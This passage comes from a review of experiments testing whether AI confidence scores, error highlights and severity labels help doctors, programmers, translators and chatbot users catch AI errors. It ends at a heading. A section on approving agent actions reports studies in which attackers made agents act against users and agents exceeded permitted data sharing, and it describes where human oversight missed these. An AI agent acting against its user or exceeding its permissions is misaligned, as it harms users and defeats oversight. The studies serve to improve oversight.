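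Training in AI literacy may not be enough either. Sánchez's review includes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had been trained.

These findings do not show that the software does more harm than good. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the later mammograms in Dratsch's experiment and half of the cases in Atman's, and systems in clinical use may be wrong less often. In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, AI led inexperienced doctors to change 4.1% of their diagnoses from wrong to right and 1.5% from right to wrong. They still missed 10.7% of fractures with AI, down from 13.8% without it.

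Sánchez's review also covers a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those missed at screening, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is good evidence that AI support did not cause more missed cancers overall. It doesn't show how often radiologists caught the AI's errors, since the AI's help on other scans could outweigh the harm from its errors.

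### Showing the AI's confidence to doctors

Many researchers, including Atman and colleagues, recommend confidence scores as a remedy for these problems. Few have tested the scores on doctors, and even fewer have reported what happened when the AI was wrong.

*Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the most useful figures. Eight pathologists classified 115 slides of throat tissue as normal, mildly precancerous, severely precancerous or invasive cancer. They did this with and without an AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. The AI displayed its suggested class, a heatmap, a confidence percentage and a label of "high" or "low" confidence. The percentage measured the gap between the probabilities of the AI's two most likely classes, so a low score meant that those probabilities were close.

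The published figures imply that the AI missed six of the 39 invasive cancers. All six errors carried a low-confidence warning, so f in the break-even formula was 100% for the most dangerous kind of error. The eight pathologists made 48 diagnoses of these slides with the AI's help and missed the cancer in 19, a catch rate of about 60%.

In five of the 19, the pathologist had found the cancer when working without the AI. Less experienced pathologists followed the AI even when it called an invasive cancer normal or mildly precancerous. A specialist also missed one of the cancers, but chose a more serious label than the AI's mild one. Overall, the software still helped, since the group missed about 54 of 312 cancer diagnoses without it and 35 with it.

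Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues conclude that less experienced pathologists ignored the confidence score. But every pathologist who saw the AI's suggestion also saw its score, so the experiment can't show whether they would have missed more cancers without the score. The researchers propose a pop-up alert for low-confidence suggestions. A pop-up would be harder to overlook, although experience with drug alerts suggests it would have to be rare.

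Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) had already tested a similar alert in *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*. They first interviewed eight doctors, seven of whom wanted an alert for very high confidence. One of the eight felt that it was "trying to push me down the pneumonia route". They then asked 33 other radiologists to look for signs of pneumonia in two sets of nine chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with an AI's prediction and its confidence. In one set, a coloured alert also appeared whenever the confidence was very high (96% or above) or very low (56% or below).

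The alerts made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong and whether its confidence was high or low. Judging by the test statistics, fewer than ten of the 33 radiologists reacted differently with an alert in each of these four situations. But the experiment had little chance of finding an effect, because each radiologist saw only one X-ray of each kind with an alert and one without. To be sure of the right answers, the researchers also used mostly X-rays on which five experts agreed, which probably excluded the difficult ones. For seven of the eight X-rays on which the AI's confidence was extreme, the average radiologist already had the right answer before seeing the AI's.

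A much larger experiment in 2022 included 132 American radiologists and 88 doctors from internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. The advice was right in six cases and wrong in two. It came with a confidence score between 65% and 94%, which the researchers picked at random, so the score did not indicate whether the advice was right. The doctors gave the right diagnosis 89% of the time with right advice and 25% of the time with wrong advice.

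The confidence level had no detectable effect on how useful the doctors found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnoses. Its effect on performance did depend on the type of explanation, but the results show how only for correct advice. With that advice, non-radiologists did better with boxes drawn on the X-ray than with a comparison image when confidence was high, and radiologists did so when it was low. The researchers had also drawn the boxes more precisely at high confidence, so the stated confidence may not have caused the difference. The main results don't split the 25% by confidence level.

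Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, report that high confidence scores led to over-reliance. They showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images, first without AI and then with increasingly detailed AI advice. As a designer would hope, clinicians trusted the AI less, agreed with it less and took longer when its confidence was below 90%.

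The claim about over-reliance depends on a 1.5-percentage-point drop in accuracy when confidence was high, which Rezaeian and colleagues report as significant (p = .020). They report a drop of 8.7 points when confidence was low as not significant (p = .675). The two p-values were probably swapped, since the much larger drop is more likely to be the significant one. If so, the significant drop was for the low-confidence images, which were probably harder for everyone. Either way, the results cannot establish over-reliance, because the paper does not split them by whether the AI was right.

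The wording of a score may also matter. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a skin cancer screening experiment in which people relied on the AI more appropriately and favoured their existing beliefs less when it stated its uncertainty as a frequency. Zhang and colleagues also used a frequency in the income experiment, but it did not improve accuracy.

Wrong AI answers with low uncertainty scores remain the hardest case for doctors too. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts saw images of blood cells with an AI's classification and an uncertainty score. Some of the classifications were wrong but had low uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the scores alone could not counter misplaced confidence in the AI, and then added explanations of where the uncertainty came from. The explanations raised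 the experts' confidence in right answers with low uncertainty and lowered it in wrong answers with high uncertainty. The researchers report no such improvement for wrong answers with low uncertainty.

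## Code completions: highlighting the tokens most likely to be wrong

Most doctors in the last section judged one finding or one category at a time. A *code completion* tool uses a language model to give a programmer many lines at once, based on a short description or the code so far. One wrong character can break the whole completion, and a single confidence score for it would not show the programmer where to look. Designers have therefore tried highlighting individual tokens, much as a spell-checker underlines words.

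The easiest way to choose which tokens to highlight is to use the probabilities the model computes as it generates code. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 30 programmers and found no benefit. Programmers worked faster when the highlights marked tokens that other people had needed to change.

### Why improbable tokens are often right

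A token's probability measures how predictable it is from the surrounding text. In code, an unpredictable token is often one of several acceptable choices. If a model gives five function names a probability of 20% each, a display that marks improbable tokens will mark whichever name the model picks. In an example from the paper, the display highlights a correct function name. It doesn't highlight a bug in the same code, a "1" that should be "-1", because the model gave the "1" a higher probability than the name.

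Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed highlighting the tokens that a programmer is likely to change or delete. Language models don't compute this likelihood, so it requires a separate *edit model* based on records of what people changed. The researchers asked nine programmers to correct completions collected in 2022 from Codex, an OpenAI model. Six people worked on each completion, and the display highlighted a token if at least four of them had changed it. The comparison display highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a threshold that marked about the same amount of text.

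The main experiment used three of these completions.

| Task | What was wrong | Marked as improbable | Marked by the edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugly Number | Syntax from another language, wrong function name | None of the obvious errors | All the obvious errors |
| Base 7 | An extra "0", a missing special case | Neither | The "0" |
| Most Common Word | Two small errors | One | Both |

For Ugly Number, Codex had written Ruby instead of Python. Once code has started in Ruby, more Ruby is very likely to follow, which probably explains why the first display left the errors unmarked.

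### What the programmers did

The participants all worked for one large technology company. Each did the three tasks with three different displays, in random order, and had up to 10 minutes per task. They could check their code with *unit tests*, which run it on sample inputs and compare the results with the right answers.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Edit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.28 min | 9.58 min | 8.61 min |
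| Tasks cut off at 10 minutes | 70% | 70% | 44% |
| Unit tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.93 | 3.92 |

People were significantly faster with the edit model's highlights than with highlights on improbable tokens (p = .003). They were also faster than with no highlights, but that difference fell just short of significance (p = .066). The number of unit tests passed did not differ significantly (p = .145).

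The time limit makes these results hard to interpret. On two of the tasks, everyone who finished in time passed every test, so the test scores mostly show who finished. The limit also stopped the slower programmers before they finished, so the edit model may have saved more time than the averages suggest.

The paper gives no catch rate, but its figures on edits are a close substitute. Highlighting the tokens that the edit model marked raised the share that programmers changed from about 47% to 65%. Most of these tokens were errors, so the two figures roughly correspond to b and h in the break-even formula, although changing a token does not always fix it. Highlighting improbable tokens raised the share changed only from 23% to 26%, so programmers did not change code that looked right just because it was highlighted.

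Programmers did not seem to neglect the unmarked text either. The published averages imply that they left about 87% of the tokens outside the edit model's highlights unchanged, whether or not they saw the highlights. Most of those tokens were correct, so this is weak evidence about u, the catch rate for unmarked errors.

### A display close to an answer key

The edit model was based on people's corrections to the same completions that participants later saw, an advantage no real tool would have. Its highlights were therefore close to an answer key, and Vasconcelos and colleagues describe it as a best case. They suggest that companies could train a general edit model on the changes that users make to code completions, but the experiment does not show how well such a model would work.

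Even a good edit model would miss some errors, because it learns only from those that people notice. If most programmers overlook a subtle bug, the model learns that the code needs no change. People also edit code for style, and a model trained on those edits would highlight correct code.

Highlighting also cannot mark code that is missing. The Base 7 task asked for a program that converts numbers to base 7, in which each digit counts powers of seven. Deleting the highlighted "0" was enough to pass all the unit tests, but the program still failed in a special case that the tests did not cover, because it had no code for that case.

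Three of the nine people who had the edit model's highlights for this task submitted code with the special case still broken, as did three of the ten with improbable tokens highlighted and two of the eleven with no highlights. These numbers are too small to show that the highlights caused the errors. The three with the edit model's highlights submitted sooner, after 6.84 minutes on average, compared with 9.05 and 7.53 minutes in the other groups. Several participants said in interviews that they took the absence of a highlight as a sign that the code was correct, which is how highlights could lower u.

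### What programmers wanted

After the tasks, the researchers showed participants pictures of other designs. Almost everyone disliked exact percentages, which they found distracting and hard to interpret. Many preferred shading that darkened with uncertainty. Participants also disliked a single score for the whole completion because it didn't help them find the error.

Participants wanted few highlights. One said, "I don't want to see a sea of color in front of me." Some asked for a slider to control how many appeared. Participants also wanted a reason for each highlight, because even the edit model's highlights left them unsure whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the line. This may be why they rated those highlights only as neutral on average.

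### Better ways to choose the highlights

Software can estimate uncertainty without records of edits by comparing several completions. *R-U-SURE?* (Johnson, Tarlow and Walder, 2023) has a model write many versions of the code and treats each as a guess at what the programmer wants. It then marks the parts of one version that would often need changing to match the others.

In a simplified version of their method, an unmarked token earns 1 point if the programmer would keep it and loses 1 point if they would delete it. A marked token earns only α points or loses only β, both less than 1, because the programmer will check it anyway. If a share p of the guesses keep the token, marking it is better when

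αp − β(1 − p) > p − (1 − p), or p < (1 − β) / (2 − α − β).

With the paper's example values of α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the software marks any token that is kept in fewer than 70% of the guesses. Johnson and colleagues report that this estimates uncertainty more accurately than token probabilities do. But like other measures of agreement, it misses an error that the model repeats in every version, and an arbitrary choice of name can still look uncertain. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) tests agreement alongside estimates from the model's internal state and from the model's review of its own code.

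*HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) tested highlights that also account for how much each choice matters. The tool looks at the other tokens the model considered at each step and generates the line of code that each would have produced. A second language model then rates how much the change would affect the program. The tool removes the highlight from a choice between two variable names but keeps it on a choice between a weak and a strong method of protecting passwords. The score combines likelihood with severity, much like the expected harm in the first section's example of a message to a patient. Programmers can open a highlight to see the alternatives, each with a short explanation.

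Eighteen programmers, mostly students, did two tasks with HiLDe and two with an ordinary assistant that used the same model. The tasks tended to produce insecure code, but the researchers did not tell participants to focus on security. Participants' final code had 2.67 vulnerabilities on average with HiLDe and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant (p = .01). They took longer to accept a suggestion with HiLDe, 76 seconds compared with 36, which suggests they examined it more carefully.

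By the paper's counts, participants deliberately repaired security problems about 30 times with HiLDe, leaving 48 vulnerabilities in their final code, and 12 times with the ordinary assistant, leaving 70. If each repair removed one vulnerability, they caught roughly 38% with HiLDe and 15% without it.

HiLDe's highlights came with alternatives and explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the highlights contributed. The alternatives probably mattered a lot, since participants using HiLDe made 91% of their repairs by choosing an alternative. Programmers in the earlier interviews had called alternatives for single tokens unhelpful, so people's stated preferences may not reliably predict what helps them.

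Everyone who used HiLDe missed a weakness that let an attacker use a link to reach files outside a protected folder. They often chose an alternative that fixed part of the file-path problem, but nobody chose the function that would have fixed this weakness. The only participant who fixed the problem completely used the ordinary assistant and had looked up the documentation.

### Severity labels in code review

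AI agents now write whole sets of code changes, which another programmer traditionally reviews before they go live. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that shows reviewers only the few regions that most need attention. It shows the most severe regions first and gives each one a severity level (error, warning or information) and a reason.

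The system also scores how far the code has drifted from the developer's request, on a scale of 0 (fully aligned) to 100. One model infers the request from the developer's conversation with the agent and related documents. Another describes what the code does without seeing that conversation, and a third compares the description with the inferred request. This can reveal missing work, which a highlight could not mark.

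In a trial rollout, the drift scores reduced misalignment between requests and code by an additional 5.76 points (p = .026). Maddila and colleagues also report that nobody had traced a defect to any change whose author reviewed it with the system. This is weak evidence, because defects may have gone unnoticed. Neither result measures the share of errors that reviewers catch, so it remains unclear how much the severity labels help them.

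Code review tools may also mark too few of the errors. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes with known defects. The best found about a third of the defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. Under the invented catch rates in the first section, flags help only if they cover more than a third of errors, so flags from even the best of these systems would neither help nor hurt much.

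### Approving the actions of AI agents

Agents also send messages, buy things and delete files, and many ask the user for permission first. The reviewer then has to refuse actions the user would not want, which can be hard. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed that an attacker had made their agent act against them, and security warnings often increased trust in the agent. Other studies from 2026 allow estimates of catch rates, but none isolates the effect of a risk or confidence label.

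The closest design to a confidence display is a checklist for reviewing answers from an agent that browses the web. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested it. The checklist showed what a correct answer required and marked each item with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. It also linked each item to the evidence and listed the agent's assumptions. Twelve people each judged four answers with the checklist and four with the agent's ordinary record of its steps. Half of the answers were wrong.

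| | Ordinary record | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Right answers rejected, of 24 | 2 | 0 |
| Confidence when missing an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts are derived from the paper's averages. The checklist did not help people catch more errors, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more right answers. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the checklist, but were more confident when they missed one. The green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting got a tick.

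Giving people more evidence seems to help more. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless by themselves in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains the full data.

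Eighty volunteers used one of four approval screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions caught | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
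| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last screen showed, for instance, that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It did not label the action as risky, so people still had to compare the action with their instructions. After adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe actions with this screen than with the full log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps with each of the two screens.

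The statements shown to participants were always correct. In a separate test, the software meant to produce them detected 89.2% of violations. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a reviewer would get no useful statement about the violations it missed.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found no sign that people were more careful when asked less often, although this seemed to happen with drug alerts. The experiment sorted an agent's actions by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. These categories indicated what kind of harm to expect, but not how bad it could be. Some of the 113 participants, none of them software professionals, set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. Others approved every action individually or had a model review the actions for them. All supervised the same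 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

People who set rules saw about 11 requests for permission instead of 18, but stopped fewer of the unwanted actions. Yan's figures imply that they stopped about 40%, compared with about 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for the model. Lax rules were not the main cause, since people chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and had personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Because Yan compared the three designs as wholes, the experiment does not show why people approved so many.

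Designers can also try to prevent bad actions before anyone has to catch them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four ways of supervising agents in a study of 48 people, *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. Agents took fewer problematic actions with plan-based supervision, but people's ability to stop the ones that still occurred did not improve as much.

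## Machine translation: error highlights for professional translators

Like programmers who use code completion, translators often correct a machine's draft. This is called *post-editing*, and *APEX-VW* (2026) describes it as a routine part of professional translation. A mistranslated sentence can read well, so translators have to compare the draft with the original to find errors. *Word-level quality estimation* software predicts which words are wrong so that an editing program can highlight them.

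Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, tested error highlights on professional translators. They planted 13 serious errors in the drafts, and translators corrected 44% of these without highlights and 60% to 63% with highlights. The benefit for errors already in the drafts was much less clear, and most of the translators did not think the highlights helped.

### How the researchers made the highlights

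The study involved 42 professionals, 24 of whom did the main task. Half of these worked from English to Italian and half from English to Dutch. They corrected translations of 51 documents, a mix of medical abstracts and social media posts, produced by an open translation model called NLLB. After a practice round, the researchers sorted the translators in each language by speed and randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator to each of four groups. One group saw no highlights, and each of the others saw a different kind.

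| Highlights | Source | "Minor" | "Major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Corrections by three other professionals | Two of the three changed the text | All three changed it |
| Detector | XCOMET-XXL, a model trained on errors that people had marked | Predicted minor error | Predicted major or critical error |
| Uncertainty | The translation model's own probabilities | Less uncertain | More uncertain |

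The researchers measured uncertainty by computing each token's probability ten times, switching off a different random part of the model each time. They highlighted the words whose log-probabilities varied most, and set the cut-offs so that the shares of minor and major highlights matched the detector's. In a preliminary check, this variation predicted people's edits better than the detector did. Plain probabilities predicted the edits worst, and highlights based on them had not helped the programmers in the last section.

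Only the detector's levels strictly indicate severity. The other two are closer to confidence scores, since "major" meant in one case that the editors all agreed and in the other that the model was especially unsure. Sarti and colleagues assumed that several editors would be more likely to notice a serious error than a trivial one, but a missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and still be easy to overlook. The researchers did not tell translators which kind of highlight they were given, or report separate results for minor and major highlights.

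### Speed, edits and remaining errors

No kind of highlight made translators systematically faster. Translators who were fast in the practice round generally stayed fast, whatever group they were in. In a final round, everyone worked without highlights. Compared with that round, two thirds of the translators who had used highlights had been slower with them on medical texts, by up to a factor of two, and two thirds had been faster with them on social media posts, by up to a factor of three. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights in medical texts led people to look up terminology, while style issues in social media posts were quick to fix.

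The paper also states that highlights made the Italian translators faster. But in its statistical model of editing time, the coefficients for the two automatic kinds of highlight seem to indicate longer times.

Other translators then marked the errors that remained in a sample of 148 passages. The table gives the average number left by each translator.

| | No highlights | Consensus | Uncertainty | Detector |
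|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text changed, Italian | 5% | 12% | 13% | 16% |
| Text changed, Dutch | 14% | 10% | 11% | 9% |
| Major errors left, Italian (55 in draft) | 19 | 6 | 42 | 28 |
| Major errors left, Dutch (39 in draft) | 24 | 32 | 18 | 30 |
| Minor errors left, Italian (95 in draft) | 79 | 38 | 77 | 71 |
| Minor errors left, Dutch (95 in draft) | 77 | 88 | 66 | 104 |

No kind of highlight was consistently best. Consensus highlights gave the best results in Italian but left more errors in Dutch than no highlights did. Uncertainty highlights left the fewest errors in Dutch but the most major errors in Italian. The two languages together had 43 major errors without highlights, 38 with consensus highlights, 60 with uncertainty highlights and 58 with the detector's. If the automatic highlights affected the overall number of major errors, they increased it.

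Each number comes from only three translators, so one careless or unusually thorough person could account for much of this. The counts also don't exactly measure how many errors the translators caught, because translators can introduce new ones. The Dutch translators who used the detector's highlights finished with more minor errors than were in the draft.

When the same annotators scored each passage from 0 to 100, these differences between the groups largely disappeared. Editing greatly improved the drafts in every group.

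### Separating real problems from provoked edits

Italian translators with highlights changed more than twice as much text as those without. The highlights may have pointed them to real problems, or the translators may have changed words simply because they were marked. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues laid the highlights that one group had seen over the edits of the group that had seen none, a method they call projection.

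If people who never saw a highlight still changed the highlighted text, the highlight probably marked a real problem, but if only people who saw it made changes there, it may have prompted them. The table compares people who saw the highlights with people who didn't, using the paper's figures for marked text and its ratios between marked and unmarked text.

| Highlights | Marked text changed by people who saw no highlights | Marked text changed by people who saw them | Unmarked text changed by people who saw no highlights | Unmarked text changed by people who saw highlights |
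|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, consensus | 18% | 37% | 3% | 8% |
| Italian, uncertainty | 11% | 25% | 4% | 11% |
| Italian, detector | 14% | 28% | 4% | 14% |
| Dutch, consensus | 28% | 26% | 11% | 6% |
| Dutch, uncertainty | 22% | 20% | 12% | 8% |
| Dutch, detector | 28% | 24% | 12% | 7% |

People who never saw the highlights changed the marked text about two to six times as often as the rest, so the highlights were on real problems. Italian translators who saw the highlights changed about twice as much of the marked text as those who didn't, and also much more of the unmarked text. Dutch translators who saw them changed slightly less of the marked text and a third to nearly a half less of the unmarked text.

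The highlights seem to have drawn the Dutch translators' attention away from unmarked text without leading to more corrections of marked text. By the break-even formula, that would make the highlights harmful overall. But not every edit corrects an error, and the Dutch translators without highlights may have made more optional changes.

Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences may explain why the two languages differed. Chance is a simpler explanation, because each language had only three translators without highlights, and the three working in Italian may have been unusually reluctant to edit.

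Projection also can't show whether an extra edit was worthwhile. An edit that only people with highlights made could fix an error that everyone else overlooked, or it could replace one good word with another. The error counts help a little. In Italian, the extra edits came with far fewer major errors in the consensus group but more in the two automatic groups.

### The planted errors

Before producing the highlights, the researchers planted the same 13 errors in the Italian and Dutch drafts. These included changed numbers, garbled acronyms, a verb with its meaning reversed and a wrong enzyme name. Six translators in each group worked on these drafts, so each group had 78 chances to correct a planted error. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

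| | No highlights | Consensus | Uncertainty | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors highlighted | – | Nearly two thirds | All | Nearly two thirds |
| Planted errors corrected | 44% | 63% | 60% | 60% |
| Corrections, of 78 | 34 | 49 | 47 | 47 |
| Wrong acronyms corrected, of 24 | 1 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| Other errors corrected, of 54 | 33 | 38 | 38 | 40 |
| Removed negation restored, of 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

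Sarti and colleagues report that translators with highlights corrected "16–20% more" of the errors. The figures are percentage points, and the relative increase was about 40%.

About half of the gain or more came from four wrong acronyms, three of them in one document, and highlights on the acronyms themselves can't explain all of that gain. One passage contained two wrong acronyms. Translators without highlights corrected neither, while those with consensus highlights made seven of the 12 possible corrections. But the consensus highlights marked only one of the two acronyms, and only in Dutch, so at least four of the seven corrections were to unmarked acronyms. Highlights elsewhere in the passage may have made translators read it more carefully, or this group may have included people who habitually check acronyms. The paper reports no significance test for the planted errors.

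The removed negation is the clearest example of a subtle error. In the Dutch version, a medical study's finding of no significant differences became a finding of significant differences. Both automatic methods marked this error in both languages, and the consensus highlights marked it in Italian, but only seven of the 18 translators with highlights restored the negation, compared with three of the six without them. Because the missing word could not be marked, any highlight must have been on words that looked fine.

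The detector missed some of the planted errors, including an *addition* (text with no basis in the original). All six translators without highlights corrected the addition, but only three of the six with the detector's highlights did. Those with highlights may have assumed that unmarked text was correct. The evidence is weak, because corrections of another error the detector missed rose from one without highlights to two with them.

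Marking an error is often not enough to get it corrected. The uncertainty highlights marked every planted error in both languages, so f in the break-even formula was 100%, but translators left 40% of the errors uncorrected.

That 100% is also probably too optimistic for the model's own mistakes. The researchers wrote the planted errors, and a model is likely to be unsure of words it did not choose, but it can be confident in its own errors. The projections give a rough idea of how well the highlights covered ordinary problems. Of the text that translators without highlights changed, uncertainty highlights covered 37% in Italian and 31% in Dutch, and the detector's highlights covered 35% and 24%. Random highlights would have covered 18% or 19%. Some of these changes were matters of taste, but the figures suggest that f was much lower for ordinary errors than for planted ones.

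### Why the translators saw no benefit

Only three of the 18 translators who had used highlights agreed that the highlights had helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. One agreed that highlights had improved their translations, and one that highlights had influenced their edits. One complaint was that the highlights were "more of an eye distraction, as they often weren't actual mistakes". Some translators had noticed that the highlights missed errors, and had started ignoring the highlights and checking every sentence. Their catch rate for unmarked errors, u, may not have fallen at all, but they also lost any benefit from the highlights.

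The measured benefit was too rare for translators to notice. A gain of about 17 percentage points on 13 errors means about two more corrections per translator over 51 documents. The highlights covered between 12% and 20% of the text, and most of the highlighted text needed no change. A translator who corrects a highlighted error also can't know whether they would have found it without the highlight.

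The translators' opinions are therefore poor evidence about the catch rate, but good evidence about the burden of using highlights, which a count of planted errors doesn't measure. Opinions can also be too favourable. For example, doctors asked for high-confidence alerts, but the alerts made no clear difference.

### Why human highlights were not much better

Sarti and colleagues intended the consensus highlights as a best case, like the highlights from the edit model in the programmers' study. On the planted errors, they did only about three percentage points better than the automatic highlights. On a scale of 1 to 5, the translators rated the accuracy of both the consensus and uncertainty highlights at 2.8 on average, and the detector's at 2.3.

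One reason is that the consensus highlights missed errors that most editors overlook, because they marked only what at least two of three editors had changed. In Italian they covered five of the 13 planted errors, compared with 11 in Dutch. Professionals also disagree about what needs changing. Even the three editors whose work produced the highlights often departed from the consensus.

When a highlight marked an error, its source seems to have made little difference. All three kinds of highlight marked the same four planted errors in both languages. Translators without highlights corrected these errors 15 times out of 24, and those with the three kinds of highlight did so 19, 19 and 20 times. A highlight shows where to look, but the translator still has to work out what is wrong. Sarti and colleagues suggest adding a proposed correction, like the alternatives in the coding tool HiLDe. This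 would also give the translator a reason for the highlight.

Professional translators also read the whole text, not just the highlighted words. Different kinds of highlight marked mostly different words, with overlaps of only 15% to 39%, but the edits in different groups agreed about 73% of the time. Better highlights can therefore help these translators less than they could help reviewers who only skim.

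### How far the results apply

Besides the small groups, the choice of texts limits what the study can show. The researchers kept only documents in which the detector found between 3 and 20 errors. This excluded texts with no apparent errors, where false highlights would be most wasteful. The editing program also lacked the spell-checker and glossaries that translators normally use, and these could have caught some errors without highlights.

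NLLB is also an older and much smaller model than today's leading language models. Better translations contain fewer errors, and the remaining errors are probably more fluent and harder to notice. When errors are rarer, a larger share of highlights will be false unless the detector also improves.

An earlier experiment suggested that low accuracy was the main obstacle. In *Investigating the Helpfulness of Word-Level Quality Estimation for Post-Editing Machine Translation Output*, Shenoy, Herbig and colleagues (2021) tested 17 people, nearly all professional translators, with one real error detector and three simulated ones. They concluded that highlights need an F1 score of at least 80% to help. F1 combines the share of highlights that are right with the share of errors that are highlighted. But no one worked without highlights, so the experiment could not show whether highlights were better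 than none. The simulated highlights also came from the same corrected translations that the researchers used to score people's work, which favoured the more accurate detectors.

A later experiment tested people who could not check the translation themselves. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish decided whether each of 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 information was safe to share with a neighbour or needed checking by someone bilingual. They judged each translation first without help and then with one of four aids. Half of the translations were good enough to share.

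One aid used the same detector as the translators' study to highlight minor, major and critical errors in three colours. It was the only aid that did not significantly improve people's decisions. A language model's written assessment helped, and so did a translation of the Spanish back into English. The most effective aid was a table of questions about the text, with answers from the original beside answers from the back-translation. Readers could see in the table that a fact had changed, but they could not learn what a Spanish word meant from its colour. Even so, participants were better at recognizing good translations than at identifying bad ones. Ki and colleagues also found that highlights and written assessments led people to change right decisions to wrong ones more often than the other two aids did.

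## Medical questions to a chatbot: one score, marked steps or marked words

People who ask a chatbot a medical question can usually check the answer themselves by opening its sources or searching the web, unlike the English speakers who judged Spanish translations. A confidence cue might help them decide which answers to check, or it might make checking seem unnecessary. Villavicencio and colleagues compared three kinds of cue on hard medical questions, and none helped people catch the chatbot's errors. Shading doubtful words made people agree with the chatbot more often, and scoring each step of its reasoning made them check less.

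The cues differed in *granularity*, the amount of text that each score covers. A long answer can mix well-supported facts with guesses and errors, which makes a single score hard to interpret (*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, 2026). Scores for steps or words could show readers which parts are likely to be wrong, but they also add more to read.

### Four versions of the same answers

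The experiment had 192 American adults, 48 in each of four groups. Nearly all had a degree and had used chatbots, and none worked in medicine. Each person answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for acne. They read a chatbot's answer and could open its links or use a web search box before giving their own answer.

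The researchers had generated the chatbot's answers in advance with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four were right and four were wrong. The content was the same for everyone, but the groups saw different cues:

- no cue
- one score, the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer, shown as a percentage and a red bar
- marked steps, a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage
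- shaded words, with a darker red background for less probable words and a slider to hide the paler shades

To shade a word, the software averages the log probabilities of its tokens, which are the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave them, and computes 1 − exp(average). Suppose the model writes "corticosteroid" as three tokens, giving the first a probability of 0.3 and the other two almost 1. The log probabilities are about −1.2, 0 and 0, so their average is −0.4 and the shade is 33%. If the word were a single token with a probability of 0.3, its shade would be 70%. With the slider at 50%, only the single-token word would be red. The averaging can therefore make a long word look safer than a short one, even if the model was equally unsure of both.

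### More agreement or less checking, but similar accuracy

| | No cue | One score | Marked steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0% |
| Final answer right | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

People who saw shaded words agreed with the chatbot significantly more often than people who saw no cue, but did not check its answers significantly more or less. Marked steps left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. With marked steps, people clicked links on 31.8% of answers, compared with 55.7% without a cue, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One score and marked steps both made people less confident in their own answers. Neither accuracy nor the time people took differed significantly between the groups.

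Villavicencio and colleagues tested more than ten outcomes, so one or two of the significant differences could be due to chance.

### The wrong answers

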